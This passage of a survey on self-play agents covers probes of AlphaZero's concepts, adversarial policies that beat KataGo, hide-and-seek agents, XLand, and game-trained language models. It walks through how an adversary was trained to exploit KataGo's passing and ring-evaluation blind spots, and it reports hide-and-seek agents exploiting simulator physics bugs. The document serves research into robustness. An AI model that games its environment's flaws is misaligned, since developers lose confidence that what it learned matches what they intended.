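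These drops measure how well the probes transfer, which may differ from how well the network understands the new positions. If the network represents the same concept slightly differently in Chess960, a probe trained on standard chess can fail even though the network still has the information. Training probes on Chess960 alone did not consistently help, but each concept had only 40 example positions.

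The network's play is more direct evidence. Lomasov and colleagues note that its rating is about 2,750 in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960. Heuristics tied to familiar arrangements would produce this drop. Look-ahead could produce it too, because even a network that calculates correctly has to evaluate the position at the end of each line, and it learned to do that mostly from standard chess.

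The probes' accuracy also fell in deeper layers, from a peak of about 80–85% to 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues' simpler explanation could also apply here. Later layers may have already used the information or stored it in a form the probes could not read.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Most of these probes can find only concepts that people have already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not have. They represented each concept as a vector v, a direction in the network's activations, and looked for the one that minimised

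‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

while meeting a set of constraints that described the concept. Minimising this sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries, which leaves out irrelevant information. For concepts that motivate a plan, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent that had not already learned it, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept. In one, most players would capture with a rook on the right-hand side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to start regrouping its pieces on the left. The researchers describe this as the only plan that keeps its advantage.

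Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions before and after studying AlphaZero's moves, and afterwards they found more of the moves AlphaZero chose. According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against traditional chess principles.

Four grandmasters is a very small sample, and they may have come to agree with AlphaZero by picking up its general preferences without understanding the concepts. Still, they improved without being able to run its search, which suggests that people can learn to recognise when some of its plans apply. They could also calculate for themselves, so the experiment does not show that recognition alone was enough.

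The study is a reason for developers not to rely on a list of known tactics, because probes for forks, pins and mate threats could all work well and still miss an unfamiliar plan.

### How to test for a threat

The best evidence of look-ahead in Leela concerns the player's own next moves. Altering activations for the opponent's replies had little direct effect, although Cruz's probes could decode information about them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. Defence and counterplay depend on what the opponent could do, so the evidence of look-ahead is weaker for them than for attacking.

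Sandmann and colleagues changed how much the network favoured moves that reduce the opponent's threats, but they did not find where it represents any particular threat. McGrath and colleagues' mate-threat probe comes closer to finding such a representation, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information.

A more direct test would combine the methods. Researchers could make pairs of nearly identical positions, with a mate threat in only one of each pair, and train a probe to tell them apart. They could then erase the information the probe uses from the network's activations and check whether the network stops defending against the mate. If the network also stopped defending when they removed the threat by moving a distant piece, it probably wouldn't be relying on a heuristic based on the king's immediate surroundings.

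McGrath and colleagues explain that this is difficult because chess concepts are often linked, so changing one changes others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen away to save it from capture puts the king in check. Altering activations directly avoids that problem, but it can put the network into a state that no real position would produce. The network might then stop defending because its processing has broken down. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the results with those of random changes of the same size, and check that the network still plays normally where there is no threat.

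## How well do the learned tactics hold against unfamiliar opponents?

A self-play agent learns only from the positions that its own games reach. By 2022, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, had trained on about 57 million games against itself, but Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. The network has to evaluate nearly all of them by their resemblance to positions from its training. Both players are copies with the same tendencies, so their games keep returning to a small subset of positions.

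More games against a copy do not always correct a network's error, because both players make the same error. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain shape as safe from capture. Neither copy then has a reason to attack or defend it, so the stones usually survive, the result agrees with the estimate, and training leaves the error in place. AlphaZero-style programs try some moves at random, but if the capture takes ten accurate moves, one lucky move will rarely expose the mistake.

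*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) includes a hand-built position in which KataGo often fails to carry out a simple winning plan. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining two of them whenever White plays between them. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that the plan is hard for KataGo because one mistake anywhere in a long sequence loses the game.

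In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that rock-paper-scissors cycles fade in games like Go as the players get stronger. If so, a program that beats everyone should be hard to exploit, which researchers can test by training an opponent against it.

### Training an opponent against one agent

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make a particular opponent play badly, using only the moves open to any player. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues used such policies to beat self-play agents that controlled simulated humanoid bodies. In simulations of this kind, an adversary can often win by causing small changes in what its victim does. But the victims performed well below human level, so they may simply have been weak. KataGo, which plays far better than any person, is a much harder test.

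Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, starting from a small network with random weights. They trained it only on its own moves so it would not learn to imitate KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to guide its moves and KataGo's network to generate the replies. The search could therefore find moves that work against KataGo even if a better player would refute them.

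A network with random weights almost always loses to a strong one, which leaves it little to learn from. The team therefore started with an early, weak KataGo network and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the newest network without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. (A visit corresponds to one of AlphaZero's simulations.)

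The first successful adversary exploited how Go games end and are scored. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, leftover enemy stones can stop a territory from counting. The adversary secured one corner and left stones in KataGo's much larger area. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, although KataGo's network typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. An older KataGo network, also playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random.

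This weakness was easy to remove. The adversary's win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo searched with only eight visits per move, and to zero when KataGo was given a hand-written rule against passing too early.

### The ring of stones

With that rule in place, the team trained a new adversary and found a more serious weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary places a small cluster of stones in one quarter of the board and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly builds a wall around the ring, conceding most of the board, and captures the whole ring.

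In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the adversary began its wall at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189. Someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary's plan is a trap that concedes a huge lead, which a competent player would keep. A novice on the research team beat it. A public version played more than 2,300 games on the KGS Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. So novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human professional. Rock-paper-scissors cycles like this were expected to disappear at KataGo's level of skill.

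In an earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reported that the adversary won 77.6% of games when KataGo used 2,048 visits per move. After more training against deeper searches, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at one million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. They estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at somewhat more than 128 visits. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a version trained with half that amount was nearly as successful.

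### How far more search helps

With unlimited search, KataGo would never fall for the trap. To see how much search it would need, the team's expert chose ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to win a game it had lost using 1,600 visits per move. KataGo found a winning move in five positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. In those eight, a longer search revealed a threat of capture that had been hidden.

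With further training, the adversary also learned to set longer traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. Earlier in training, against a KataGo with much less search, the average was 6.4. Some of this difference could be because a deep search escapes the shorter traps, leaving only longer ones among the adversary's wins. The researchers think this effect is small because the adversary won most of its games.

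In other positions, no realistic amount of search was enough. The team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits for a single move in each, but it chose a losing move every time. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search can detect the danger only by following a line of play all the way to the capture.

### An adversary fitted to its victim

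The adversary has a similar problem, because it has learned to beat KataGo in particular. Without further training, it won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Both programs also misjudge rings, and people have beaten them with the same idea.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the adversary did worse because it had memorised KataGo's habits. While preparing the ring, it leaves open replies that would ruin the plan, because KataGo happens not to play them. It often blunders away a winning position and then regains it, because KataGo rarely punishes the blunders. A different program may play the right reply by accident, even though its network still rates the ring as safe. Wu noticed that people who use the trick usually close off these escapes once they are winning.

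This is an expert's impression from watching games, but it fits one result from Wang and colleagues. When they retrained the adversary to beat newer KataGo networks, its win rate against the old network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

People can also learn the general idea from the adversary's narrow version of it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on KGS, a version of KataGo. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He later beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

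A weaker player can sometimes be harder to trap. Partway through training, the adversary relied on a related attack against large groups, which worked well against strong KataGo networks without search but less well against a very early one. The early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. The stronger networks had learned to skip such moves, which is efficient as long as they judge the danger correctly.

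### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but in the middle of one side instead of in the corner.

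Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Another retrained adversary, which builds a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

The December network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. One adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by creating a situation in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to recapture one stone but cannot, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so KataGo had the necessary information. More search helped more against this attack than against the rings.

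For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. Yet the last adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

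The team also trained a new adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the arms race did give KataGo some protection.

The third defence was to use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board in small overlapping patches, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. A vision transformer can combine information from distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own games and estimate that it plays as well as top humans at 32,768 visits.

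It also misjudged rings. A retrained adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how vulnerable later versions are.

### Why the networks misjudge rings

Wu suspects that the network rates a ring of stones as very safe because it counts the same empty points several times. A group is safer when it has more empty points next to it, so the network has to add these up as information passes from stone to stone. In an ordinary chain, the information stops at the end. In a ring, it can travel all the way round, and the network may have no way of detecting that it has returned to stones it has already counted.

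Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in KataGo's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The winning player and the best move were the same in both, yet some of these changes altered KataGo's evaluation dramatically. In layer 26, a few sets of activations differed strongly within the pairs, and Wu's training on ring positions had changed the same ones. This suggests that the closed loop itself causes the error. However, the team did not alter those activations to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, so the differences may result from a mistake made in earlier layers.

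The other explanation is that self-play does not cover enough of the game. Rings are rare in normal play, and a program that rates them as safe has no reason to attack them when it plays itself. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely remaining cause. Wang and colleagues add that the method in *Approximate exploitability* beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits, so a trained opponent can exploit at least one self-play program besides KataGo.

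But poor coverage cannot be the whole explanation. In the arms race, KataGo played nearly a fifth of its games against an opponent that built rings, and it still failed when the ring or the stones inside it looked slightly different. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle. The transformer does not rule out a problem with how networks count either, because it could have learned the same faulty method. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer, or another design, might avoid the problem.

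The two explanations are compatible. A network may learn a way of counting that works for almost every group in its own games, while self-play produces too few games in which that method loses. Training on rings would then correct the network's errors on the shapes in the training data without replacing the method. To separate the causes, researchers could train the same network design with ordinary self-play and with a much more varied set of opponents, then compare how accurately each version evaluates rings that neither has seen.

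### More varied opponents, and what they cost

Developers can fix a weakness by hand, but only once they know about it. Go programs often misread ladders, for example, so Wu added a separate routine that works them out and passes the answer to KataGo's network. People had used KataGo for years as a practice partner and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the ring before their adversary did.

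A more general remedy is to train against opponents that are not copies of the agent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. In a similar league for Go, an exploiter that discovered the ring would keep winning until the main agent learned to defend against it. Another method, policy-space response oracles, trains a new agent to beat a mixture of the existing ones, adds it to the population and repeats.

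Both teams see promise in population methods and in equilibrium-finding methods such as DeepNash's, but neither tested them on Go. Wang and colleagues expect populations to need more computing power than plain self-play, since every additional agent has to be trained. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. All nine adversaries ended up attacking rings, so a league could use a lot of computing power on exploiters and still miss other weaknesses, such as the one that led KataGo to give away two stones.

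Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning while it is in use. The original ring adversary practised for about a million games against opponents that never learned from their defeats, and an agent that adapted would be harder to exploit in this way. But its developers could no longer assume that people were playing the agent they had tested.

Even an incomplete defence can increase the computation an attack needs. The original adversary needed about 1,200 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to reach a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits. Retraining it against the May 2023 network took nearly as many GPU-days, and it won only 47% of games. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate from the trend that reaching 90% against that network would take about 10,000 GPU-days.

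## What tactics appear in simulated physical worlds, and do they carry over to new tasks?

The ring adversary was an unfamiliar opponent for KataGo, but the game stayed the same. To test whether learned skills carry over to new tasks, researchers have often used agents that control bodies in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how solid objects move and collide. These agents push, grab and run rather than choose from a list of legal moves, and they can use anything the simulator allows, including things its designers overlooked.

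### Wrestlers and penalty kicks

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in four contests. In sumo, each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. In a penalty shoot-out, one agent kicks a ball at a goal and the other defends. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. If a sumo match is a draw, both agents get −1,000, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

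An untrained humanoid cannot stand up, let alone win, so the team began by also rewarding basic skills such as standing and walking. They then phased this help out:

r(t) = α · s(t) + (1 − α) · R(t)

Here s(t) is the reward for basic skills at step t, and R(t) is the contest result, which is zero until the last step. The factor α shrinks to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training. When agents kept the basic-skills reward throughout training, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. These agents lost clearly to agents trained mostly on contest results, so the more elaborate tactics came from the competition.

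Two of those tactics look like feints. Close to the ball, the kicker moves quickly left and right, and the defender has learned to move in response. The defender does not know the kicker's next action, so a step that sends the defender the wrong way works as a bluff. In one sumo run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The sidestep may be only a dodge, since it succeeds whenever the charging agent cannot stop in time.

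Bansal and colleagues describe both behaviours as attempts to fool the opponent, based on what they saw in recorded contests. They did not count the movements or measure whether the kicker scores less often without them. Comparing how the defender moves after a feint and after a direct approach would show whether the feint works.

In humanoid sumo, agents that practised against versions from the later half of their opponent's training history won an average of 63% of games against agents trained in other ways, compared with 25% for agents that practised only against the newest version. Agents trained for a long time against one opponent also did badly against opponents from a separate training run, which is consistent with the later success of adversarial policies against simulated humanoids.

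To test transfer, the team removed a trained humanoid wrestler's opponent, set the inputs describing the opponent to zero, and applied a gust of wind every 50 steps. The wrestler received no further training. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned to walk alone. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95.

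This result shows zero-shot transfer of balance. The test could not show whether a feint carries over, because the wind task had no opponent. The comparison also favours the wrestler, because sumo rewards staying upright, while the gusts hit the other humanoid as it walked. Comparing the wrestler with a humanoid trained alone to withstand random shoves would be fairer and would show whether competition added anything.

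### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated area with random rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward. At each step after that, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, while the seekers receive the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents gain nothing directly by touching a box or a ramp.

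At first, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a fort that the seekers could not see into. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After another 10 million games, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the fort.

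The researchers expected the progression to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built their fort.

Locking a ramp is an indirect tactic in the board-game sense, because the hiders do it while no reward is available and it helps them only by limiting what the seekers can do later. Like O's defence in noughts and crosses, it became worth learning only once the other side had an attack to stop. None of the six stages requires a bluff. A fort blocks the seekers' view, but it does not mislead them about where the hiders are.

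The later stages depended on the scale and design of the training. The standard version took 34 hours to reach ramp defence, and versions that learned from much smaller batches of experience never did. Training also used a value estimate based on the whole scene, including objects the agent could not see. Without this extra information, agents given the same computing budget never got beyond using ramps. Bowen Baker told Inverse that around 4,000 games ran in parallel and that all of the nearly 500 million games took less than five days.

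Variety in the setup also affected which tactics appeared. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had a single agent. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages, and single-agent teams reached only two. In some of these simpler worlds, the hiders never built forts and instead ran away carrying boxes as shields. The reward was the same in every case, so a developer could not have predicted the tactics from the reward alone.

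### Tactics the designers did not intend

Agents can ride boxes because they move by applying a force to themselves, which the simulator allows even when they are not touching the ground. If an agent standing on a box grabs it and pushes itself forward, the box moves too. OpenAI, which ran the project, acknowledges that it did not know the environment supported some of the strategies that appeared.

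Other tricks exploited errors in the simulated physics. According to Inverse, agents found they could remove ramps from the game by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles. Packt Hub describes seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. It also reports that, before the team added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally ran away endlessly with a box.

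An agent that finds such a flaw has concealed nothing from its developers, who could watch the games. Its reward depends on what happens in the simulator, and training does not distinguish intended uses from unintended ones. Tactics that rely on an error in the simulated physics would probably fail in the real world or in a more accurate simulator.

The agents also surprised their developers when the physics worked properly. In a variant of the game, three hiders protected food from two seekers, who could not move for the first half of the game. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during that time and walled them in with boxes. This strategy follows from the rules, since a trapped seeker cannot collect food.

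### Five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues then gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. They compared these agents with agents that had no previous training and agents that had trained on a curiosity reward. This reward was 0.1/√N for reaching a state for the Nth time, so it shrank with each visit.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result after hide-and-seek training |
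|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than after curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
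| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final score as with no previous training, but slightly slower learning |

In the counting test, the researchers kept the trained network fixed and trained only a new output stage to read its memory. In the other four tests, the agents kept learning, so these tests address the intermediate claim of generalisation, that previous training helps an agent learn something new. Their support for it is weak because the gains were small and most of the results come from only three training runs per group.

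The lack of improvement in shelter construction is striking because the task is so close to what the hiders had learned to do. OpenAI concludes that the agents have the skill to build shelters but cannot use it in other contexts after a little further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's representations of its skills are entangled, so further training cannot easily separate fort building from the rest of hide-and-seek. They attribute the gains in the other tests to reused features, such as ways of representing objects, rather than reused skills.

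Comparing agents saved at different stages of training provides some support for this. On lock and return, which tests navigation and memory, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as later ones. So where hide-and-seek helped with building, learning to make forts does not seem to have been the reason. On counting, first-stage agents did very well, but later ones lost the ability.

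The team also tested the agents in larger games without further training. The agents had trained with up to three hiders and exactly two ramps. With four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. So their tactics carried over to games with more players and objects, but the rules and goal of hide-and-seek stayed the same.

### Many games instead of one

OpenAI expected skills to generalise better if future agents had to use them in more varied environments. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind explored this idea in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) using XLand, which generates simulated worlds and the games played in them.

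An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players. The world specifies the terrain and the starting positions of players and objects. Goals are built from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. Each relation φ has the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, and the reward at each step is

r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

The index i runs over the alternative ways to satisfy the goal, and j over the conditions each one requires. Suppose the goal is "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow one, or see the opponent". An agent that holds the purple sphere but is far from the yellow one gets 0 for the first alternative, but it still receives 1 if it can see the opponent. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation per player, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's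 sight.

During training, the system adjusted the mix of tasks to the agents' performance. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the previous one, and earlier agents joined the pool of other players. Training therefore included a form of self-play, but many of the games were cooperative or had only one player.

The developers kept some games out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and report that the agent played them well without further learning. In one game of capture the flag, the agent found the opponent's cube and carried it back to its own base. The opponent then took the cube back using a gadget that briefly removes a player from the world. The agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, though that is a much lower standard than playing well.

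This is much better evidence of zero-shot transfer than the wind test, because the agent had to pursue new goals against other players. But the new tasks combined object types and basic relations familiar from training, the controls were the same, and the agent received a description of its goal.

Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as a set of heuristics that work in many games but are not ideal for any one of them. For example, the agent tends to remove another player who is holding an object relevant to its goal, whatever that player intends. This is a useful defence against a rival, but it could also interrupt a partner who was bringing the object over.

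XLand also supports the intermediate claim. After 100 million steps of further training, which took about 30 minutes, the agent improved greatly on new tasks, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. Earlier training helped the XLand agent more than it helped the hide-and-seek agents, which fits OpenAI's expectation about variety. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the XLand agent also had a different network design and training method, and was told its goal.

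### Learning a new task within minutes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next agent, AdA, and an extended XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The main addition was a set of "production rules", which make objects disappear and others appear when a condition is met. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. The system can hide all or part of a rule from the agent, so AdA had to discover some of the rules for itself.

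AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can experiment at first and use what it learns later. Suppose it must hold a purple cube in a world that has none. On the first attempt, it might try combinations that destroy the objects it needs. On the second, it might immediately combine the yellow sphere and black cube to make the purple cube.

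AdA's network weights stay fixed while it adapts to a new task. The developers trained it to make good use of its memory across attempts, choosing tasks near the limit of its ability and dropping those that were too easy or too hard to learn from. On unseen tasks designed by people, AdA improved about as quickly as trained human players.

AdA's first attempt at an unseen task tests zero-shot transfer. Its improvement over later attempts supports a version of the intermediate claim, since earlier training has made it a faster learner. But AdA is weaker evidence about tactics learned from rivals, because a program selected its training tasks by difficulty, whereas in hide-and-seek the difficulty came from opponents that were also learning.

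### Successors in 2025 and 2026

XLand-MiniGrid, released in 2024, keeps XLand's ideas in a much simpler form. It replaces the 3D worlds with flat grids, and a single graphics processor can run thousands of them at once. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent isn't told the goal or the rules and has to infer them from what it sees and the results of its actions.

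*CODE-SHARP* (2026) used the same environment to test a method that discovers skills and represents them as programs that calculate rewards. The 20 test goals were to pick up particular objects, some of which the agent first had to make, and to unlock two doors. The method's median success rate was 79.2%, compared with 29.7% and 2.2% for two other methods. *CODE-SHARP* also tested the method in Craftax-Classic, another simulated world. The results support the claim that the training method works in more than one environment, but they do not show that an agent trained in one can perform well in the other.

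*SIMA 2* (2025) provides more direct evidence of transfer. It presents a generalist agent for virtual worlds that practises tasks, then trains on its attempts after a version of the Gemini model has scored them. After practising in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, the agent also did better on most tasks in natural environments where it had not practised. This supports zero-shot transfer of whatever it had learned, although the developers call the evidence initial.

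SIMA 2 generates its own experience, but unlike a self-play agent, it does not have to beat a copy of itself. The XLand-MiniGrid tests likewise measure task completion rather than the ability to outwit an opponent. These projects show how to train adaptable agents, but they do not show whether a feint or an ambush learned in one world would appear in another.

### A self-play agent for Generals.io

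Self-play has continued to spread to richer games. Straka and colleagues trained an agent for Generals.io, a strategy game in which two players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each side has, so players can infer some of what is happening out of sight.

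The game rewards long preparation. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, which weakens the player for a while, but the castle then produces new units for the rest of the game. Both players move at the same time, and in the online version they have half a second per turn.

Besides beating the two strongest human players, the agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test on the public site. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Straka and colleagues trained it with a policy-gradient method closely related to the one used for Ataraxos, the Stratego program, so its success is good evidence for the first claim of generalisation, that the training method carries over to another game with hidden information. But the network started with random weights and trained only on Generals.io, so it used nothing learned from Stratego.

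The method needed some adjustment because an untrained agent almost never captures the opponent's general when the two generals are at their normal distance, so it has no wins to learn from. The team started with the generals two to six cells apart and increased the distance in stages. Like the early reward for standing up in sumo, this made the agents good enough to learn from competition.

One of the network's attention heads also appears to track the enemy general's likely position from indirect information. Straka and colleagues divided the board into 64 blocks and recorded which one the head attended to most. After the players had met but before the general was visible, this was the block containing the general on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Before the players met, the figure was only 3%. The team did not alter the head's activations, so they have not shown that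 the agent uses this estimate to choose its moves.

They also did not measure how often the agent deceives its opponents. They mention feinting towards one side to disguise an attack on the other, but only as something the game allows. The public replays could provide evidence, for example by showing whether the agent sends small forces to one side shortly before a large attack elsewhere, and whether its opponents move their defenders in response.

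The trained agent's ability to transfer is also untested. Generals.io has a team version and a free-for-all, but Straka and colleagues trained and tested only the two-player game. Their simulator uses the same format for observations and actions in all three modes, so the trained network could play a team game without retraining. However, it has no experience with allies, and it has learned to track only one enemy, while a free-for-all has several.

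## Do language models trained on games reason better outside them?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model has learned from a large amount of human text before it plays its first game. It reads a description of the board, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. Self-play can therefore change how the model reasons in writing, and the model can apply the same way of reasoning to an algebra problem, where knowing good chess moves would not help.

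Researchers test for this kind of zero-shot transfer by training a model on games and then giving it questions in mathematics and science. The gap between training and test is much wider than in XLand's generated tasks. But an algebra problem has no opponent, so a better score is not evidence that the model would bluff or set traps outside its games.

### One model on both sides

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, a game in which two players trade resources they value differently. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter "base" model, meaning it had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

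One model plays both sides. On each turn, it receives the state of the game and its player role. It writes its reasoning and a move, and a program extracts the move and updates the game. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the winner wrote, including the reasoning, more likely, and everything the loser wrote less likely.

In noughts and crosses, the player who moves first wins more often, whatever either player writes. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average b of the results for each role in each game, and train on the difference between the result R and that average:

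b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, and A = R − b

If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, its average score is 0.4, so a win counts as about 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, whose average is −0.4, a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. The model learns most from unexpected results and gets little credit for having moved first.

When Liu and colleagues trained the model without these averages, its written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

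*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method but replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints and share the score. It also scored each turn separately by adding up the rewards from that turn onwards and subtracting the average for that role.

### Scores on mathematics and science

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after training it on games, using eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions): six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. The model's average accuracy rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and its accuracy on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. Training only on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, produced most of the average gain, raising accuracy to 43.4%.

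The larger Qwen3-8B-Base improved by a similar amount, from 39.5% to 49.6%. Models that had already received further training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved by 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model that had been trained to reason improved by 1.4.

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which also had reasoning training. After the model trained on all three of their games, its average on seven benchmarks rose from 60.7% to 62.8%, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from 39.4% to 34.9%. The gains were larger in systems where several agents discuss each question. The model's average rose from 72.5% to 76.0% in a debate system and from 79.1% to 82.2% in a cooperative one.

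Yuan and colleagues' most striking result is a 10-point gain in the cooperative system on AIME24, a mathematics competition. It has only 30 questions, so the gain is three more correct answers. They also conclude that competitive games help with debate and cooperative games with collaboration. The model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game, did improve least in debate, but in the cooperative system it tied with the model trained only on poker.

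### Does the opponent have to improve?

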